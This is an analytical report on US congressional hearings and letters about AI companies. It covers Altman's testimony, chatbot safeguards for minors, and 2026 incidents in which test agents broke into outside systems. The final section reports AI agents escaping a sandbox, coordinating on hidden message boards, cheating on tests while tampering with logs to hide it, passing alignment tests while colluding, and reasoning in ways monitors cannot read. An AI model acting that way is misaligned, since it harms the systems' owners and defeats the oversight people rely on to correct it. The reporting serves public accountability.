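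He had already explained the change in an interview at the TED conference in April 2025. He said that he had since learned more about how government works and no longer thought an agency was the right proposal, although very advanced models would still need some form of external safety testing. At the hearing he stressed competition, warning that ill-considered rules could slow the United States down. He also cited competition to explain a change at OpenAI. In 2023 he had told senators that a nonprofit governed the company, which then capped its investors' profits. The nonprofit still appoints the directors, but the caps are gone. According to Daily Journal, he testified at the Musk trial that OpenAI removed them only after its leaders changed their view of what it needed to stay competitive.

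Altman may have honestly changed his mind about an agency, and he had a reason to, because Chinese companies had released much stronger models by 2025 than they had in 2023. But OpenAI's lobbying suggests that the company was never as keen on binding rules as Altman sounded. Documents that *Time* published in June 2023 show that in 2022, before he testified, OpenAI had urged European officials not to classify general-purpose models such as its own GPT-3 as high-risk. Eight days after his testimony, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned AI law, but he withdrew the threat within days.

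OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $1.76 million in 2024, according to its disclosures. In August 2024 the company opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier AI. In March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for ideas, it proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would shield companies from state laws. Together, these positions would have left OpenAI without binding safety rules from either California or the federal government.

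Altman's advice was more specific in June 2026, when he met lawmakers in Washington and urged them to reject any requirement for federal approval before a model's release. He also asked them to give the Commerce Department more money to test models and to hire experts in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, attributes this account to people familiar with his message. President Trump had just signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily let the government test their models for up to 30 days before full release.

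Altman's request for more government testers matches what he said in 2023 and goes further than his lukewarm answer about standards in 2025, but he dropped the government's power to stop a release. That power would have made his original proposal a check on him, because a tester who finds a serious danger in a voluntary programme can only ask the company to wait. One could reasonably object that if officials lack the expertise to judge a model, compulsory approval could delay useful products without making them safer. Building up the expertise first would answer that objection, but Altman did not propose adding the power later.

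### Which statements held

The table compares six statements with what followed. Blumenthal told the 2023 witnesses that the Judiciary Committee swears in witnesses by custom.

| Statement | Under oath? | What followed | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023: an agency should license the most powerful models | Yes | He opposed mandatory vetting in 2025 and federal approval in 2026 | Changed opinion |
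| Altman, May 2023: OpenAI tests every new system extensively before release | Yes | Murati testified that he wrongly told her a model could skip the safety board; he rejects claims that he is dishonest | Disputed fact |
| Altman, May 2023: "I have no equity in OpenAI" | Yes | He confirmed an indirect interest in 2026 | Disputed fact: true of direct equity, arguably misleading |
| Amodei, July 2023: models could enable many more biological attacks within two to three years | Yes, by committee custom | Anthropic added safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule the danger out | Disputed fact: a forecast only partly borne out |
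| Amodei, July 2023: models should have to pass tests before release | Yes, by committee custom | Anthropic opposed penalties before harm in 2024; he proposed a disclosure law in 2025 | Changed opinion, in part |
| Altman, May 2025: federal AI standards are not needed, though they could help | Unconfirmed | He asked Congress in 2026 to fund more federal testing | Changed opinion, in part |

The table shows no broken promises, mainly because the senators obtained so few promises. They asked the executives what Congress should do, but rarely what the companies would do if Congress did nothing. Altman promised to send Kennedy more information about safety tests and offered to follow up with Ossoff about thresholds. Nobody got him to commit OpenAI to holding back a model that failed an outside test, or to supporting a licensing bill once someone introduced one. Either commitment would have been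 much harder to reinterpret two years later.

### Did friendly hearings let executives write the rules?

Critics argue that such hearings give executives a platform to design their own regulation, and the 2023 hearing offers plenty of support for this view. The newsletter What Did OpenAI Do This Week? (2023) called the questioning "pretty soft" and reported that Altman had impressed lawmakers at a private dinner beforehand. When Senator Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules himself, Altman said that he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers at Altman's 2025 hearing as "largely friendly and deferential".

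The senators were friendly to Altman, but Congress never enacted his first proposal, a licensing regime. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for legislation that included licensing by an independent body, but it did not become law. Some critics suspected that Altman wanted licensing to keep out smaller rivals, though he had asked the senators to exempt small companies and open-source developers.

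The industry's goal in 2025 was easier to achieve. Congress had no general AI law, so executives who opposed one only had to give legislators reasons to wait. The hearings may have strengthened the case for inaction, but companies did not get everything they wanted from the Senate. Altman had told the Commerce Committee that he favoured a single, light federal approach, and that summer the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, pushed for a moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

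Altman also told each committee something close to what its leaders wanted to hear. Blumenthal opened the 2023 hearing by saying that Congress had failed to regulate social media in time and must not repeat the mistake. The Commerce Committee's 2025 hearing had "Winning the AI Race" in its title. This match makes testimony a poor guide to what a company will support when a specific bill could bind it, though the match may be a coincidence, since the technology and the competition had both changed between the hearings.

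Defenders of such hearings reply that even a soft question puts an executive's words on the record. The equity dispute supports their point, because without Kennedy's question Molo would have had no sworn Senate statement to put to Altman in 2026. The Mendocino Voice describes Molo challenging Altman over that statement, after listing former colleagues who had testified that Altman misled them.

Yet Molo worked for a competitor who was seeking tens of billions of dollars in damages and Altman's removal, so he had every reason to choose the most damaging reading of the statement and no reason to ask what OpenAI's safety tests had found. Senators could have used the record for public purposes, but they had few chances to question Altman again. He next testified in Congress two years after his first hearing, before a different committee, and he did not testify at Hawley's hearing in September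 2026.

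## Did hearings and leaks change how chatbots treat children?

In September 2025, two subcommittees of the Senate Judiciary Committee held hearings about technology companies. They heard from former Meta researchers and from parents who blamed chatbots for their children's deaths or injuries, but no chief executive testified. Between August and November, Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, a service where users create and talk to AI characters, restricted what their chatbots could do with minors. Some changes came within days of a letter, a lawsuit or a hearing, so working out what caused them requires knowing the order of events.

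| Date in 2025 | Scrutiny | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Reuters reports on Meta's internal chatbot rules | Meta confirms that it has removed passages on romantic roleplay with children |
| 15 August | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into Meta | |
| 25 August | 44 state attorneys general write to AI companies | |
| 26 August | The parents of Adam Raine sue OpenAI | OpenAI says it is working on corrective measures |
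| 29 August | | Meta restricts its chatbots' conversations with teenagers |
| 9 September | Two former Meta researchers testify | Meta rejects their claims |
| 11 September | The FTC sends orders to seven companies; California's legislature passes a chatbot bill | |
| 16 September | Parents testify | OpenAI announces new rules for teenagers |
| 29 September | | OpenAI releases parental controls |
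| 28 October | Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduce the GUARD Act | |
| 29 October | | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November |

### Meta's leaked rules

Reuters had obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable behaviour for the company's chatbots. The rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. *The Wall Street Journal* had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. Meta could have blamed that on a malfunction, but written rules with senior approval made that explanation much harder to defend.

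Meta changed the rules before any senator got involved. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them earlier in August, and called them erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies. The leak almost certainly caused the change, because Meta itself linked the removal to Reuters' questions and no lawsuit or new law explains the timing as well. But the change was modest. Stone said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and the company declined to provide the updated document, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the old rules.

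The next day Hawley (2025), who chaired the Judiciary subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg. He asked for every draft of the rules, the company's safety reviews, and documents showing who had decided to change the rules and why, all by 19 September. When an AFP reporter asked about the inquiry, Meta repeated the sentence about its "clear policies" that Stone had given Reuters (ARY News, *Meta probed over AI chatbot talk with children*). On 19 August a second group of senators sent Zuckerberg a letter, which the Office of Senator Schatz (2025) published.

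Meta announced a larger change on 29 August, saying it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and to avoid romantic conversations with them. BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns* notes that this followed criticism from both parties and the letter from the attorneys general. Meta presented the change as part of learning how young people use its products. Hawley's inquiry may have contributed, but so may other events in those two weeks. The Reuters report had centred on romance, while most of the topics Meta now blocked concerned mental health. The lawsuit over Adam Raine's suicide, filed against a competitor three days earlier, could explain the mental health restrictions at least as well as Hawley's inquiry.

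In 2023, Senator Ed Markey warned Meta about the risks its chatbots posed to minors. He wrote again after the Reuters report and told the company that it had disregarded his warning. His first letter was not accompanied by a leaked document or a family's lawsuit. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a senator's letter has little effect by itself.

### What the September hearings added

Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, former Meta employees who had studied how people used the company's virtual-reality products, testified on 9 September before the subcommittee that had questioned Altman in 2023. Sarah Wynn-Williams, another former Meta employee, had testified before Hawley's subcommittee five months earlier. Sattizahn and Savage said Meta's lawyers had suppressed or reshaped research on harm to children in virtual reality. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a family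 said strangers had sexually propositioned a young child. He said his superiors ordered the evidence deleted.

Meta said the allegations relied on selectively leaked documents that created a false narrative. It also said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, on subjects including young people's safety. Approving the studies doesn't settle whether lawyers interfered with the results.

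The two researchers' evidence was about headsets, so it probably had little to do with the changes to chatbots. But it suggests that leaks can make later oversight harder. The whistleblowers say Meta's lawyers began to screen sensitive research more closely after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave the company's internal studies to Congress in 2021. If they are right, Haugen's disclosure led Meta to keep fewer records that a later committee could demand.

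The parents testified before Hawley's subcommittee a week later. Matthew Raine's son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after long conversations with ChatGPT. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024, aged 14, after an extended relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. A mother from Texas, who testified as Jane Doe, said her son had harmed himself after using Character.AI and was living in a treatment centre.

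The hearing gave these families a national audience, but the lawsuits had already revealed most of the facts. Garcia had sued Character.AI in 2024. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) reports that the Raine family alleges OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content but never ended a conversation or alerted his parents. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, and the family replies that a user could easily get around those prompts. A court can test both claims against the company's records, which the subcommittee could not do that afternoon.

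Jane Doe also made a less widely known claim. She testified that Character.AI had forced her into private arbitration and had argued that the terms her son accepted at 15 limited its liability to $100. The company denied offering her $100 or claiming that limit. If her account is correct, a contract would have kept her case out of open court, and a Senate hearing was one of the few places where she could describe it publicly.

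No executive had to answer the parents. Zuckerberg had turned down an invitation to testify, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). Hawley repeated the invitation after the parents spoke, but as a subcommittee chair he could not subpoena Zuckerberg. Two days later, Hawley requested documents from other companies too and told Zuckerberg that recent testimony had expanded the investigation. BABL AI reports that Meta handed over some material. Hawley wanted to know who approved the rules on romance and how long they had been in effect, but neither he nor Meta appears to have published a full answer.

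### What moved OpenAI

Hours before the parents testified, Altman announced that OpenAI was building a system to estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT. If the estimate was uncertain, OpenAI would treat the user as a minor. ChatGPT would not flirt with teenagers or discuss suicide with them, even in creative writing. If a teenager appeared to be considering suicide, OpenAI would try to contact the teenager's parents. If it could not reach them and harm seemed imminent, it would contact the authorities.

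OpenAI had started work on safety changes before the hearing, although the timing of its new rules makes the hearing look decisive. AFP's *US regulator probes AI chatbots over child safety concerns* (2025) reports that shortly after the Raines sued, OpenAI said it was working on corrective measures and acknowledged that ChatGPT did not consistently suggest mental health services to suicidal users in long conversations. On 2 September it promised parental controls within a month. Planning an age-prediction system also takes longer than the week or so of notice that usually precedes a hearing. Altman said the new rules put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom.

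The lawsuit probably prompted much of the work, and the hearing probably determined when OpenAI announced it. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, said that making announcements on the eve of a damaging hearing is a common industry tactic. The tactic may still benefit children, because a specific public promise is harder for a company to drop quietly. OpenAI released the parental controls on 29 September, roughly on schedule.

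### The FTC's orders and Character.AI's ban

On 11 September, the FTC's commissioners voted 3–0 to send compulsory 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they develop and approve characters, how they test for harm before and after release, and how they enforce their own age limits.

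Lawsuits and insiders both contributed to this step. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) opens with Adam Raine's death. A second commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, said she was concerned by reports that employees might have warned their companies about releasing companion chatbots without enough protection for young users, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC probes AI ‘friendship’ chatbots for risks to kids*. The parents' hearing took place five days after the orders, so it can't have prompted them.

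Character.AI made the most drastic change. On 29 October it said that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November and would be limited to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. The company cited news reports about teenagers and AI chat, and questions it had received from regulators. It was the only one of the three companies to give regulators' questions as a reason for its main change.

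Character.AI was also under strong pressure from elsewhere. Several families were suing the company, and the GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots for minors nationwide, had been introduced the day before. The bill is unlikely to have caused the decision in a single day, although Character.AI may have expected it. California's new law, SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October, required safety measures such as protocols for users with suicidal thoughts and reminders to minors to take breaks. It did not require companies to shut minors out, so it does not by itself explain the ban. Character.AI also had less to lose from the ban than a company with a younger audience would have. Its chief executive said that minors made up less than 10% of its users.

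The FTC probably influenced Character.AI, but nobody outside the company can separate that influence from the effect of the lawsuits. In January 2026 Character.AI settled several of them, including those brought by Garcia and by the family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide in 2023.

### Did the safeguards arrive, and do they work?

The companies delivered most of what they announced, though some of it came late. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026, four months after Altman described it. Meta promised in October 2025 to let parents block their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, but in January 2026 it decided to suspend teenagers' access to those characters while it built a new version. Character.AI removed open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, as promised.

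Introducing safeguards doesn't prove that they protect anyone. When a *Washington Post* columnist tried OpenAI's parental controls soon after their release, he got around them within minutes by logging out and creating a new account. In November 2025 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had sent a witness to the parents' hearing, published tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI run with a Stanford psychiatry laboratory. The testers found that the chatbots had improved at responding to explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but often missed warning signs of other conditions, especially in long conversations. The group judged all four unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support.

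Both tests took place before OpenAI introduced age prediction, so they can't show how often the system classes a child as an adult. That error matters most, because a misclassified teenager loses the protections that depend on age. OpenAI and Meta can measure the error rate, while an outside tester with a handful of accounts can only estimate it.

Lawsuits have continued. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counted at least 75 against AI developers over alleged harm from chatbots, many involving children. We can't tell from this number whether the safeguards failed, because families often sue long after the events and some of the cases concern adults.

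The FTC study could provide better evidence, but more than a year after the orders the agency had not published its findings. In June 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the report could give lawmakers empirical evidence for debates that relied on anecdotes and high-profile incidents (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*). The study will also inform the agency's enforcement strategy. Many states have passed laws in the meantime.

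### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced six weeks after the parents' hearing, is the clearest product of the Senate's inquiry. It would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 and require them to verify users' ages. Companies could face criminal penalties if their products engaged children in sexually explicit conversations or pushed them toward self-harm.

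Senators narrowed the bill before the Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026, with several bereaved parents in the room. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the original bill would have made it a crime merely to offer a chatbot that posed a risk of sexual conversations with minors. The amendment softened that offence but raised the maximum fine to $250,000 per offence. It also limited compulsory age checks to companion chatbots, which the bill defines as those designed to simulate friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapy.

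That definition could leave out ChatGPT, the product at the centre of the Raine case. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, and OpenAI could argue that it did not design it as a companion, even if a lonely teenager used it as one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says important definitions remain unclear, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*. It also objects that age checks threaten privacy and free expression. Senator Alex Padilla voted for the bill but also worried about the security of the data companies would collect. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes both bans and compulsory age verification, arguing that they copy ineffective social media rules and could cut children off from useful tools. She prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented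 harms.

The privacy objection is serious, since checking that a user is an adult means checking adults too. A rival bill from Senator Ted Cruz and three colleagues, the CHATBOT Act, would rely on family accounts that parents manage. But parental controls would not have helped much in the cases the Senate heard unless parents had known to turn them on, and Nhando points out that the parents in these lawsuits did not know what was happening. Cruz voted for the GUARD Act in committee but said it still needed revision.

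The bill did not pass the Senate despite the unanimous vote, and there is no sign of a floor vote before senators left for the midterm elections. Broader child-safety legislation also stalled. In June, the House passed a package that omitted the Senate's "duty of care", a requirement that platforms take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. Just before the recess, Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass the Senate's version by unanimous consent, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*.

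States have moved faster. By June 2026 at least seven had passed specific restrictions on how chatbots interact with minors, according to MLex (2026). The Senate hearings can't have prompted the first law in the recent wave, California's SB 243, because legislators passed it before the parents testified. Technology companies also helped write many of the later bills, and NPR found that some of those enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots from their rules. Juliana Peralta's mother, Cynthia Montoya, has been asking Colorado's lawmakers for stronger protection.

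The GUARD Act will expire if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. The committee approved the bill unanimously, so its passage may depend less on which party is in charge than on whether the leadership gives it floor time.

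## What did legislators learn from the 2026 break-ins by AI agents?

The companies involved announced the break-ins by AI agents themselves, whereas most of what the public knows about chatbots and children came from leaks and lawsuits. Legislators therefore started with a public account of the break-ins and had to find out what was missing from it.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents got out of a closed test environment onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agents were responsible. On 30 July Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Meta disclosed a similar breach on 5 August. The Next Web's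 *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026) points out that no regulator caught any of these incidents.

### From a private meeting to public letters

Senator Mark Warner, the most senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, invited Altman and Jensen Huang to his office in the last week of July. His spokesperson confirmed the plan but would not say what was on the agenda (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*). Such meetings may inform a senator, but they produce no testimony that anyone else can check. By the end of September, OpenAI's spokesperson was citing "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties.

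At the end of July, two members of the House Homeland Security Committee, Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published, they questioned how rigorously OpenAI secures and monitors its testing environments. As of 10 August, this was the only request to the company backed by a committee.

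That day Greg Casar and other House Democrats wrote to Altman and Amodei. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, counted 29 signatures on the letter to OpenAI and 22 on the letter to Anthropic. Everyone who signed the Anthropic letter had also signed the other one, so the letters represented 29 people, all members of the minority party.

The members asked OpenAI to release the logs of the incident and answer 23 questions by 24 August. They asked how often its models had reached the internet without permission, and for details of a Reuters report about disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests. The last question in the text published by Representative Casar's office (2026) begins, "What does OpenAI still not know about the Hugging Face incident?"

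Anthropic had blamed its three incidents on a faulty test setup, not on the models' aims, saying the models believed that the internet they had reached was simulated. The members noted in the letter on Representative Casar's website that the published evidence for this belief appeared to be the models' own written reasoning, and they asked whether the company had tested its explanation in any other way. Anthropic's own researchers had found that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour.

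Casar also led a letter urging House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders separately asked Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to pause the development of new models.

### What the companies answered

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline. According to CNA's *OpenAI is building 'automated shutdown' capabilities for AI tools*, the company said its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", it would monitor its agents' actions more closely, and it had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests. For much of the rest, it referred the members to public material, including a conference presentation, its own 26 August report and an independent investigation.

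OpenAI did not provide the logs. Representative Casar called the response "insufficient" and listed nine unanswered questions in a follow-up letter, which his office released on 2 September. He asked whether OpenAI had told law enforcement about the incident, what had happened to the data and passwords the agents took, and whether the safeguards OpenAI's own policy required were in place before the test began, among other questions. OpenAI had acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, but it did not describe or count them.

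Anthropic's reply did not satisfy Representative Casar either. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from his office, quotes him telling Amodei that the company had failed to fully answer most of the questions. One was how many times in the past year an Anthropic model in internal use had acted outside its authorised limits. Casar asked both companies for better answers by 15 September.

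The companies had some reason to withhold raw logs, because other attackers could learn from them which weaknesses the agents had used. That is a good reason not to publish everything, but a weak one for refusing to show the logs to a committee in private or to say how many incidents there were.

OpenAI had already given three outside researchers six days of access, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies the risks of AI. They produced a 91-page report. Platformer, a technology newsletter, noted that OpenAI did not have to make this much detail public. But OpenAI also limited the investigation. Casar wrote that the researchers could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July and did not see everything the models had produced. They could not investigate the message boards that agents had been using since May.

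### The senators' inquiries

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley both sent letters to Altman on 9 September. Blumenthal's seven questions drew on discoveries by people outside OpenAI (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had communicated through an abandoned German website for weeks. Blumenthal asked how the company had failed to notice.

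He also asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises the company's board, had learned of the break-ins, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. The answers would show whether anyone with authority over Altman had tried to use it.

Hawley accused OpenAI's leaders of knowingly taking a risk. International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) quotes his claim that OpenAI knew about the unsanctioned message boards by May, and that in early July its leadership approved restarting the tests "without understanding what the agents were doing".

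Most of the chronology behind this charge comes from OpenAI's account, as reported in The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026). In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI says nobody understood the implications at the time. The company resumed the tests in July after rebuilding the affected service, and the agents soon set up their message board again. They found and used Hugging Face credentials between 10 and 12 July, but OpenAI's security staff did not notice unusual activity until 19 July.

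Hawley and OpenAI therefore disagree more about what the company's leaders understood than about what happened. Casar added in a follow-up letter that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, which makes the company's explanation harder to accept but doesn't prove that the alerts reached Altman or whoever approved the restart. Hawley asked for internal messages, which could settle the point.

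On 10 September, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess OpenAI's models. According to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), the company responded to the senators' inquiries by pointing to its "extensive investigation" and detailed report. It is unclear whether OpenAI later gave Blumenthal or Hawley written answers.

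### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Hawley held his hearing on 30 September, a day before his deadline. He said he had invited Altman and that Altman had declined. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation arrived on a Friday, five days before the hearing (*Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

That was short notice for a chief executive and left Hawley little time to insist. If Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, had announced a subpoena that Friday, the committee's 72-hour rule, which excludes weekends, would have prevented him from issuing it before the day of the hearing unless he certified that it was urgent.

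In Altman's absence, the senators heard from outside experts. Chris Painter of METR testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. According to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. He called the break-in an "offshoot" of that larger effort.

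Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people. Senator Ruben Gallego asked him when AI systems might start to communicate in ways that people can't reliably follow. Hobbhahn answered "minus 12 months", meaning that they already had. He said that researchers studying an OpenAI model the previous year had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that people could not fully understand. He knew of no reliable technical solution. This matters for future oversight because investigators had worked out what the agents were doing in July partly by reading what the agents wrote. Blumenthal had warned in his letter that changes in OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could make such investigations harder.

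Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, told senators there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He said they would then run groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and people would depend on explanations written by AI to understand what was happening. His forecast is informed opinion about the industry's future, and it doesn't help establish what OpenAI's leaders knew in July.

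Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing law offers some remedies. Victims could sue under state negligence and product-liability law, and regulators could act against unfair or deceptive practices. Criminal law fits less well, because many hacking offences require proof of intent, and lawmakers wrote that requirement with human offenders in mind. Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm even if it took reasonable care.

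A day earlier, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face break-in. The group wants a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit".

The senators disagreed about how stricter rules would affect competition with China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Rick Scott, also a Republican, stressed the need to stay competitive. The disagreement did not follow party lines exactly. Gary Peters, a Democrat, worried that slowing down could put the country at a disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits, while Hawley, a Republican, wanted tougher rules than most of his party. Gallego doubted that China would leave AI unrestricted, and asked why a government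 that restricts the internet so severely would let AI agents run out of control in its own economy.

Gallego's point is a good answer to the claim that China would tolerate rogue agents, but a weaker answer to the concern that China would keep building more capable agents. The hearing was poorly placed to settle the matter because no witness on the panel came from the government or specialised in Chinese policy.

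### How much of this was new?

Most of what the senators heard about the break-in was already public. The table lists the main facts and where they came from.

| Fact | Who made it public | Did legislators bring it out? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face and OpenAI, July | No |
| OpenAI staff saw warning signs in May, and testing resumed in July | OpenAI, 26 August | No |
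| About 1,200 agents coordinated and about 700 joined the attack | METR and Redwood Research, 26 August | No |
| OpenAI is developing automated shutdown controls | OpenAI, in its reply of 31 August | Probably |
| Agents left nearly 20,000 posts on a German website | Outside researchers, by 9 September | No |
| The test involved about 10,000 agents | Painter, 30 September | Possibly; Casar's and Blumenthal's September letters don't mention it |

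Legislators did better at showing what information was missing. Before Casar's letters, readers of OpenAI's statements could easily have missed that the company had never said how many times its models had escaped. At the hearing, a witness with no stake in defending OpenAI also gave the main findings under oath. Krishnan reports that several senators backed Painter's call for more public reporting of such incidents.

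### New York brings the companies to the table

Five days later the New York City Council obtained sworn testimony from the companies, which Hawley's subcommittee had not done. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to attend only after being threatened with subpoenas, and SpaceXAI ignored the subpoena it received. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, notes that this was the first hearing before all 51 members since 2022, and that the Council subpoenaed two of the former insiders who testified, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had worked at Google DeepMind. Jacob Coxon, who had recently quit Anthropic, came voluntarily.

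The companies' witnesses disclosed little. When Council Speaker Julie Menin asked them to quantify the worst-case risk, Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said, "I don't know." She added that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, since none was acceptable. Her answer was defensible because nobody can quantify the risk precisely, but it gave the Council no way to judge whether OpenAI's precautions matched the danger.

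Only a more senior witness could have answered some of the other questions. Altman had just told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, and Menin asked the company representatives why the public should accept that. Dwyer replied that some risks are clearly unacceptable, but as many people as possible should be able to benefit. Dwyer also said, according to Dugan of *The Wall Street Journal*, that she had not been involved in OpenAI's decision to dismiss safety researchers and did not know whether the company had fired them for sharing information. The threat of a subpoena can bring a company to a hearing, but the company may still send a witness who took no part in the decision being examined.

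The former insiders were more useful. Kokotajlo said that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had earned "reasonable-looking scores" on tests of whether they would behave as intended, yet coordinated in secret. Turner said he had sent Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures for a deal with the Pentagon. He said that Hassabis had passed the proposals to two policy executives, and that Google signed the deal while the executives were still evaluating them. This is one man's account of a company he left in protest, but none of the companies' witnesses discussed how a particular leader had handled a warning.

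### Why did OpenAI slow down?

OpenAI changed its conduct several times during these months, and the first changes came too early for Congress to have caused them. By 24 July the company had promised to publish a technical report once it finished its review. In an interview published on 28 July, before any committee members had written to him, Altman said that OpenAI had "paused training" after detecting the incident. Casar's group later asked whether he meant all of OpenAI's models or only the prototype involved.

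On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training where models improve through trial and error. It came before the inquiries by Blumenthal and Hawley but eight days after the House letters, so timing alone doesn't rule out some influence from Congress.

The incident better explains the pause. OpenAI linked the pause to security work, and it had just learned that agents could gain administrator access to its infrastructure and hide their activity for weeks. It would have had strong reasons to stop even if no legislator had noticed. The House members could not force a pause, and OpenAI missed their deadline for a letter.

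Officials with more leverage were also watching. The House letter mentioned reports that OpenAI was about to show its most powerful model to the White House for approval. If so, the company needed to convince officials that it had its agents under control, which would have been much harder if it had kept training as before. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve every record of the incident, which suggested they were considering legal action. The FTC was also looking into the industry.

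The role of customers is harder to establish. Businesses that give AI agents access to their systems had reason to worry, but the clearest early pressure came from within the industry. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail about the attack. A day earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about it, saying the company was still investigating. OpenAI's promise of a technical report followed within a day, so pressure from peers and the press probably did more than Congress to produce that report.

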